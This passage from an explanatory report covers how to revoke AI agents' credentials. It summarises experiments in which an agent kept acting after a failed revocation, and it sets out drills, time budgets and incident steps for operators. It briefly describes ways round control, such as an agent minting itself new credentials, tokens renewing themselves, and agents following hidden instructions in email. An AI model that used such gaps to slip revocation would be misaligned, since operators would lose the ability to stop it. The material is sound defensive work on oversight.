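They tested such a repair in a simulation of 1,000 gateways, which could recover missed revocations from one another and from a shared log. When 20% of the gateways missed the original message, each gateway accepted an average of 0.9 revoked calls, compared with 50.5 when gateways relied on checking a log at intervals. When half missed it, the average with repair was still only 1.7, but the system needed 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit of 8.1 that the team had set beforehand.

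### The same failure with a live agent

In the 16-machine test, the team had fixed the list of calls in advance. A real agent can respond to a refusal by trying again, switching tools or giving up. Liu and colleagues therefore took an agent that other researchers had written, ran it on OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini model, and gave it ten tasks involving files and databases. They revoked the agent's access after its first tool call finished but before it received the result.

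| | Revocation reached the gateway | Receiver saved it but didn't pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files and databases | 0 | 145 |

The gateway refused every call after a normal revocation and allowed every call after the faulty one. This result is more useful than the two call totals, which aren't directly comparable because the agent made few further attempts after a refusal but continued working when its calls succeeded. In two of the 20 faulty runs, the agent made no later calls, and in two more its calls changed nothing, so a failed revocation gives an agent an opportunity to act that it might not use.

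The agent was also not very good at the tasks, succeeding in only 4 of 60 runs, although the team had revoked its access in 40 of them. A more capable agent might make better use of the access it should have lost.

Liu and colleagues list several ways to handle high-impact work while a revocation is incomplete. For example, the billing agent's refunds could pause until every gateway has sent a receipt, go through a separate check with the issuer, or stop altogether. The experiments don't show that one policy suits every system, and the team treats the choice as dependent on the application.

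### A worker with two sources of permission

An old permission can also survive in places other than a gateway. Zhu and Wang consider a remote worker that has permission from two independent sources, A and B. At the example company, source A could be the sales team and source B the recruiting team, both using the same worker agent to book hotel rooms.

The worker has reserved a room for the sales team, and a message in a queue will later turn the reservation into a paid booking. The company then withdraws the sales team's permission. It receives an acknowledgement that the task is cancelled, revokes the token and sees the local program exit. All three reports are accurate, but the message is still in the queue, so the booking can go through.

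Blind revocation would shut down the worker and everything it is doing, including the recruiting team's bookings, which are still valid. A lenient company might leave the worker running because the recruiting team still authorises it. The sales booking could then go through using the worker's remaining permission, although nobody on the recruiting team asked for that booking.

Zhu and Wang propose tracking which source authorised each piece of work. The issuer first records that the sales team's permission has ended, and issues nothing further under it. Each service that can complete a booking then adds a check just before an action takes effect, which they call a fence. The fence blocks any booking that relies on the sales team's permission and lets the recruiting team's bookings through.

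A booking might take effect after the issuer revokes the permission but before the hotel's system starts blocking requests that rely on it. The hotel's system must record each such booking. Every other item still outstanding under that permission also needs a recorded outcome, such as refused, expired or moved to the recruiting team's permission.

Moving an item requires a new decision about exactly the work that remains, and the recruiting team's permission must be enough on its own. If company rules require both teams to approve a booking, that booking can't continue after one team withdraws.

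The company also has to account for messages in transit. The worker's system could correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before sending a booking message, and the hotel's system could correctly report an empty incoming queue just before receiving it. Someone who combined the two reports would wrongly conclude that no messages remained. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message its own identifier and require a record of how it ended.

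### Three verdicts and 17 tests

The company can then reach one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** The evidence is complete, and the withdrawn permission can't authorise any further action at the listed services.
- **Not quiescent:** The evidence shows that something relying on the permission is still active.
- **Indeterminate:** Evidence is missing or contradictory, so nobody can tell.

"Quiescent" refers only to the withdrawn permission, so the worker may still be busy with the recruiting team's bookings. Neither of the other verdicts becomes "quiescent" just because time passes. If the hotel's system doesn't respond for a day, the verdict is still "indeterminate".

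Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases and recorded a trace, or log of events, for each. The most informative cases gave a worker program an action to carry out and then tried to stop it in different ways:

| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 | Took effect |
| Also ended the permission at the issuer | 1 | Took effect |
| Also installed a fence where the action takes effect | 2 | Refused |
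| Restarted the system after installing the fence | 1 | Refused |
| Tried the action from a program with outdated records | 1 | Refused |

The action was already scheduled before the controller acted, so the fence accounts for the difference. Ending the permission at the issuer prevented new grants but didn't stop the scheduled action. The remaining ten cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and work that needed permission from both sources. All 17 cases had the expected results. A second program, written separately to check the traces, produced the same result in every case and rejected 44 traces that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide errors.

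These results show that the program follows its own rules in the chosen cases. The tests contacted no outside service, and the "actions" were harmless records in a local file. Zhu and Wang also prove that their method never wrongly reports "quiescent", but the proof assumes that the company has listed every service the permission can reach and that each one enforces its fence. The guarantee would not cover an old server missing from the list.

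Liu and colleagues likewise built the receivers and gateways in their main test, although Keycloak and the live agent came from others. They reproduced the failure with an independent permission-checking program, so a quirk in their own gateway code is less likely to be the cause. Neither paper measures how often revocations remain incomplete in commercial products.

A tool that reports nothing about its work can't get a "quiescent" verdict, for much the same reason that C0 to C3 can't prove completion. Suppose a supplier's booking tool accepts jobs but offers no way to check their status, block them or see their results, and sets no time limit on them. The tool might have dropped the sales team's job, or the job might still be waiting. Both cases look identical from outside, so the company can't determine from the available evidence which one is true.

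A reliable time limit would help even if the tool reported nothing else. If the company knows that the tool discards every unfinished job after an hour, it can assume after that hour that the job is no longer running, provided that the job couldn't create other work. The company can also put a gateway it controls between the tool and the payment system, and block the final payment there.

### What revocation cannot undo

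Revocation and fences affect only future actions. If a thief copied the customer list at 9:15, revoking the token at 9:20 leaves that copy on the thief's computer. Any passwords in the copy keep working until someone changes them, as with the keys in the support records stolen through Drift. The agent may also have put the data into a report or passed it to another agent, and revocation doesn't delete those copies.

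Revoking a credential also doesn't undo actions that have already taken effect. A refund paid at 9:10 stays paid, and an email sent to a customer stays in the customer's inbox. The company may be able to recover the money or send a correction, but Zhu and Wang treat this as separate work that needs its own permission. The billing agent can't do it with the revoked token. If the token stopped working after 25 of 40 refunds, someone with another credential has to find out which 25 went through and decide which to reverse.

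## What operators should test before an emergency

To cut off the example company's billing agent, the person on duty needs to find the right credential, have permission to revoke it, and be able to tell afterwards whether the tool has stopped accepting it. An engineer will probably say the company can do this, but the company can test each requirement on an ordinary working day, with a pass or fail result for each.

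### Finding the agent behind a credential

In the inventory test, someone picks a credential, and the engineer on duty has five minutes to name the agent that uses it, the person responsible for that agent, the tools that accept the credential, and any other secrets its holder could read. The test fails if any answer is missing or wrong.

The tester should pick credentials from the issuers' lists and the tools' logs, because a sample from the company's inventory can't include a credential that nobody recorded. If 10% of the company's credentials were missing from the inventory, a random sample of 20 from those lists and logs would include at least one of them about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20).

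Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a fictional exercise for incident teams, shows what such a test could catch. In the exercise, a company that sells booking software to hotels has a support agent whose credential can read and change every customer's records. Company policy says such credentials expire after 90 days, but nobody added this one to the rotation list. When an engineer goes to revoke it, they find two credentials with the same name. Someone created the second one eleven days earlier from the account of a contractor whose work had ended in the spring. An inventory therefore needs each credential's unique identifier as well as its name.

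People are also slower to revoke a credential when they don't know what depends on it. An engineer who can't tell whether deleting a key will stop invoicing has a reason to wait. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, and the figure doesn't show why each owner left a secret in place.

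### Who may revoke at three in the morning

The authority test is an unannounced night-time call asking the person on duty to revoke a test credential. They pass if they revoke it within the time limit without needing anyone's approval. The company should repeat the test with that person unavailable, to find out whether the deputy has the same permissions.

In the next test, the company's single sign-on (one login for many systems) has failed or an intruder controls it. The engineer needs another way into each issuer's administration tools, usually an emergency account that doesn't depend on the normal login. Someone has to log in with that account and revoke a test credential, because an emergency password that nobody has tried may have expired. The account also needs an owner, a place in the inventory and an alarm that goes off whenever someone uses it. In the hotel exercise, the contractor's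 account stayed open because it was outside the company's normal login system.

The third test is whether the agent can issue itself a new credential. In a test environment, a tester uses a copy of the agent's permissions to try to create a key, add a service account, change a role and register a new client. Every attempt should fail. If one succeeds, someone who stole the agent's credential could do the same before a revocation takes effect.

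An agent can also get a new credential without trying to evade revocation, because a program that uses workload identity federation requests another token whenever the old one stops working. Operators should therefore leave the program running after revoking its token and check ten minutes later that the program is still locked out. If it has regained access, they have to disable the service account or the rule that allows the token exchange.

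### Logs that show each credential's use

For the log test, one person makes a call with a test credential, and a second person has five minutes to find that call in the tool server's log. The entry should include the credential's identifier, the time, the action, the caller's network address and whether the tool accepted the call.

The agent's own log isn't enough, because it doesn't show when someone else uses the agent's credential. In the hotel exercise, the team first reads the agent's log, which shows 214 changes to 19 customers' records between 02:40 and 03:55, all linked to one support ticket. The team spends most of an hour considering explanations such as a misleading ticket and a new model version. Then a team member opens the log of the system the agent calls, which shows that someone outside the agent's network used the same credential at 01:10, before the ticket existed, to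 export every customer's guest records.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that when an intruder acts under a trusted agent's identity, the audit records look legitimate, which delays detection.

Testers can estimate how long it would take to detect a stolen credential by using a test credential the way a thief would, from an unfamiliar address at an odd hour, without warning the monitoring team. They then measure the time until someone raises the alarm. Detecting a real theft may take longer, because the thief could imitate the agent's usual traffic.

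### A revocation drill

The provider delays measured so far range from seconds to 23 minutes, so a company has to time its own credentials. A drill can do this without touching a real agent:

1. Create a test credential of the same type as the agent's, from the same issuer, and limit it to a test folder or database table.
2. Run a small program in each region where the agents or tools operate. Each program calls the tool once a second on a new connection, and each call writes its own serial number to the test table.
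3. After five minutes of successful calls, revoke the credential by the route the company would use in an emergency, and note the time of the command.
4. Keep calling until the provider's stated maximum delay has passed and no region has had an accepted call for ten minutes.
5. Find the last accepted call in the tool server's log. The time from the command to that call is the revocation delay.
6. Check the test table for any record written after that call. Look again the next day for delayed work.
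7. Repeat on other days and at other hours, with a new credential each time.

Step 2 uses new connections because a program that keeps one connection open may reach the same server every time. Step 4 requires ten minutes of refusals because some servers may accept a deleted key long after others refuse it. If 5% of calls still succeeded at random, a program calling once a second would get a full minute of refusals about 5% of the time, but almost never ten minutes of them. If a service revokes credentials within a few seconds, the program should call more often, since one call a second gives only a coarse measurement.

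Step 6 checks the last of the six stages of a revocation, in which no forbidden action takes effect. To make this step harder to pass, the tester can use the credential to schedule a write for an hour later, then immediately revoke the credential. If the write still appears, the company needs a way to cancel scheduled work as well as revoke credentials. The tester can also create a refresh token and a sub-agent's token before the revocation and try both afterward.

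The operator should write down the pass criterion before the test starts, for example "no region accepts a call more than 60 seconds after the revocation command, and no later record appears". If even one region accepts a single late call, the test fails.

A test credential can't show what will break when someone revokes a real one, so the company should also revoke and replace one working agent's credential at a planned time, with the agent's owner watching. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* suggests choosing one service that people depend on and one everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, and repeating the task after each test to confirm that the service still works.

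### What ten successful trials show

If the company runs the drill ten times and every revocation takes effect within 60 seconds, the next one could still take longer. Even if each revocation had a 26% chance of exceeding 60 seconds, all ten would pass about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, ten passes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

With n trials and no failures, the highest chance that remains plausible is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

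| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are upper bounds, and the real chance may be close to zero. The same ten trials also give a less pessimistic estimate. If conditions don't change, the eleventh delay has a one-in-eleven chance, about 9%, of being the longest so far. That is an average, and the 26% is higher because it allows for the possibility that the first ten trials were lucky.

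Both calculations assume independent trials. Ten revocations in one afternoon may all run while the network is quiet, so the company would learn less from them than from ten spread over two weeks. A revocation tested from three regions still counts as one trial, because all three results depend on the same revocation. An automated drill that runs once a night would reach 59 trials in about two months, and would also show when the provider's system changes.

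If one of the ten trials exceeds the limit, the highest plausible chance rises to about 39%. The company shouldn't discard that trial and run another to get its ten passes. It should find out what caused the delay, or set a longer limit and plan for it.

### A time budget

Operators can then use these measurements as a time budget in the exposure formula. Suppose the company takes 10 minutes to detect a theft, 5 to decide on revocation and 1 to carry it out, and uses an older Google API key that may keep working for 23 minutes after that. The thief makes five calls a second, and the key won't expire before revocation takes effect.

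| Step | Minutes | Calls by the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the theft | 10 | 3,000 |
| Decide to revoke | 5 | 1,500 |
| Issue the command | 1 | 300 |
| Wait for the revocation to take effect | 23 | 6,900 |
| Total | 39 | 11,700 |

Each minute saved at any step prevents 300 calls, so the company should start with the last step, where time is easiest to save. If the service offers a type of key that stops working about one minute after it is revoked, switching to it takes a single change to the agent's settings and cuts the total to 17 minutes and 5,100 calls. Having software make the decision and issue the command would save at most 6 minutes, or 1,800 calls. Alternatively, 15-minute tokens would limit a thief who can't renew them to 4,500 calls.

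Once the revocation delay is down to a minute, detection takes 10 of the remaining 17 minutes, so it is the step to improve next. It is also the least certain estimate in the budget. In the hotel exercise, the first alert is an email from a hotel at 08:15, about seven hours after the export, and the engineer goes to revoke the credential about 75 minutes later. Detection takes up about 85% of that time, so a faster revocation command would have made little difference.

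In that story, an outsider noticed the problem first, which is a reason to give customers and suppliers a monitored address for reporting problems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends such a channel.

The FBI guide gives figures to compare with the 39 minutes. In one security firm's cases from 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of another firm's cases, intruders were stealing data within 72 minutes. These were ordinary network intrusions, whereas a thief with an agent's key may have access to the data from the start. The AI agent in the case Microsoft disclosed started copying secrets after five minutes, so a 10-minute alarm would have come too late.

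### The order of actions in a real incident

The first step is to stop the agent. This ends any harmful calls the agent itself is making, for example because it followed hidden instructions in an email. It also makes the logs much easier to read, because any further call with the agent's credential must come from someone else or from work the agent left running. It doesn't stop a thief who has copied the credential. Stopping the agent should take seconds. If it takes longer, a second person should start revoking the credential in the meantime.

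Next, the engineer revokes everything the agent can authenticate with, starting with refresh tokens and login secrets, then access tokens, any tokens held by sub-agents and any second credential with the same name.

Revocation can destroy evidence. In the hotel exercise, the team has to choose between revoking both credentials at once and keeping one active as a lead. *Key Practices* puts collecting evidence ahead of shutting down the activity in its list, although its practices are meant to apply throughout an incident. Under the time budget, each minute the team spends copying records allows another 300 calls. The company can avoid most of this conflict by continuously sending logs to a system the agent can't reach, and by preparing a script that saves the credential's creator, creation date and last use just before revoking it. If a service can disable a key without deleting it, disabling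 it also preserves the record.

If drills have shown that revocation takes minutes, the engineer should use a broader block to stop the agent in the meantime. Depending on the service, the engineer might suspend the agent's whole workspace, apply an organisation-level deny policy, refuse the agent at the gateway or turn off refunds at the payment service. The block can stop more legitimate work than revocation does, so the company has to know beforehand which other agents it would affect. If each agent has its own workspace, it may affect none. The company should also time the block in a drill, because it may have its own delay.

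The company then replaces every secret that the credential could read, which is the slowest part. This includes secrets that the logs don't show being read, because logs may be incomplete and a thief needs only one missed key to return. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked after the July break-in, along with infrastructure that operators replace instead of altering. The company should first replace secrets that can create other credentials. It shouldn't start this step until the tool has stopped accepting the stolen credential, or the thief may read the new secrets.

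Replacing only the secrets that a scanner confirms as working is also risky. The Hacker News reports GitGuardian figures suggesting that sorting secrets by validity alone misses 46% of the critical ones.

The agent restarts last, with a new credential, after the company has fixed the leak that exposed the old one. Otherwise, a debugging line that printed the old key to a log will print the new one there within minutes. Before the restart, the company should also narrow the agent's scope and cancel or approve each job it left in a queue. *Key Practices* similarly calls for verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume. It then covers contacting affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. The engineers will still be busy, so someone else should handle these messages.

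### Automatic revocation and false alarms

Software that revokes a credential as soon as an alarm goes off eliminates the time a person would take to decide, but it also acts on false alarms. If a company has one real theft in two years and two false alarms a month, only one of its 49 alarms in that period is real. If each false alarm stops one agent for 15 minutes, the company loses 12 hours of one agent's work to the 48 false alarms. In return, it avoids a five-minute decision during the theft, which would have allowed 1,500 calls with the stolen credential.

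Automatic revocation is well worth 12 lost hours over two years for the billing agent, because 1,500 calls could mean 1,500 refunds. It probably isn't worth that for an agent that only drafts replies from public help pages. If all ten agents share a key, each false alarm stops all of them and the loss rises to 120 agent-hours, so separate credentials also make automatic revocation less disruptive.

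Whether software should suspend an agent automatically depends as much on what triggered the alarm as on which agent it is. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy credential, so its use is almost never a false alarm, and software can safely suspend the agent whose files held the decoy. A call from outside the agent's listed network addresses is nearly as strong evidence, as long as the list is up to date. A sudden rise in calls is much weaker evidence, because the agent may just have more work than usual.

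An attacker might also trigger a revocation rule on purpose. If the rule revokes a credential after several failed logins under an agent's name, a stranger can stop that agent without stealing its credential. Rules should therefore act only on calls that present a valid credential. A mistake in a rule could also stop all the agents at once. To limit this, the company could let software suspend at most two of its ten agents in an hour and require a person to suspend the rest, though that person would have to act quickly if a shared credential store were breached.

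The automatic response should usually be a suspension, which a person can undo quickly. The company has to confirm in a drill that the tool servers enforce a suspension as quickly as a revocation. It should also deliberately set off a false alarm and time how long the agent takes to return to work, because the estimate of 15 minutes per false alarm is only a guess until this is tested.

Governments are encouraging this kind of preparation. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports numerous incidents at US government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations in which attackers used AI agents to work faster and against more targets. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency is urging tighter access controls and advance authorization. In its guide, the FBI asks organisations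 to identify which containment actions, including revoking credentials, can run automatically under conditions set beforehand. People remain responsible for those choices, which they make before a warning arrives.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) argues that ordinary incident frameworks deal poorly with AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. It warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may then make the opposite mistake and suspend far more than it needs to. The inventory and log tests reduce that risk, because a team that knows which agent used a credential can stop only that agent.

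### How the tests compare with official guidance

Official guidance supports most of these tests but leaves the time limits to the operator. *Key Practices* calls for least privilege, mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", drills, and a written policy that software can enforce in defined situations. It sets no time limit for "rapidly" in that practice. Its ten practices are voluntary and build on NIST's current general guidance in the incident response guide (SP 800-61r3) and the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0.

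*Key Practices* is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says some practices may suit companies that deploy them. It focuses on incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, not those caused primarily by an attacker's hidden instructions. A thief using the billing agent's token would be an ordinary security incident, so a company needs a response plan that covers both kinds. The first steps can be the same, which helps when nobody yet knows which kind of incident it is.

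NIST (2026) finalised its token guidance on 15 September. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that it covers how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. The draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), set a baseline token lifetime and allowed flexibility depending on whether the system could revoke tokens and detect theft. The earlier comparison of revocation and expiry supports that approach, and a drill gives an operator evidence for choosing a longer or shorter lifetime.

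Galluzzo and Regenscheid also divide the work between provider and customer. The provider typically issues and signs tokens and keeps the infrastructure's logs, while the customer sets permissions, manages its applications' secrets, runs exercises and responds to incidents. An operator can use this division to decide which failures to raise with its provider. For example, the provider usually has to fix slow revocation, while the customer has to fix a missing inventory entry. The draft applied only to systems that use signed tokens, so a company with old-style API keys, some of which had the longest measured delays, can't assume that the guidance covers them.

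Guidance on agents' identities is less settled. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. By late October, NIST had published design principles in a blog series that includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The Australian-led guidance is more direct about what to avoid. It warns that attackers can steal keys that are static, shared between agents or badly protected, and that an agent may keep acting on an old permission if the system checks permissions only at startup. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude the example company's billing agent.

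### Checklist

The time limits below are starting points, and companies should set their own limits from their time budgets. Each company should run the tests every three months and after any change of issuer, gateway or credential type.

| Test | Pass |
|---|---|
| Pick 20 credentials from issuers' lists and tool logs | For each one, the engineer on duty names the agent, owner, tools and readable secrets within 5 minutes |
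| Call the person on duty at night, then the deputy | Each revokes a test credential within 5 minutes without further approval |
| Repeat without single sign-on | The emergency account works, and its use sets off an alarm |
| Try to create new access with the agent's permissions | Every attempt fails |
| Leave the agent's program running after revocation | It is still locked out 10 minutes later |
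| Look for a test call in the tool server's log | Someone finds the credential, time, address, action and result within 5 minutes |
| Use a test credential from an unfamiliar address | The monitoring team raises the alarm within 10 minutes |
| Revoke a test credential while calling from every region | No region accepts a call after the chosen limit, in at least 10 trials on different days |
| Check for effects after the revocation | No new records appear, including from scheduled jobs |
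| Try the related refresh and sub-agent tokens | The issuer and the tools refuse them |
| Apply the broader block | It takes effect within its own limit and stops only the expected agents |
| Revoke and replace one working agent's credential | The everyday task still works, and the agent returns with its new credential |
| Set off a false alarm | Software suspends only the intended agent, and a person restores it within 15 minutes |
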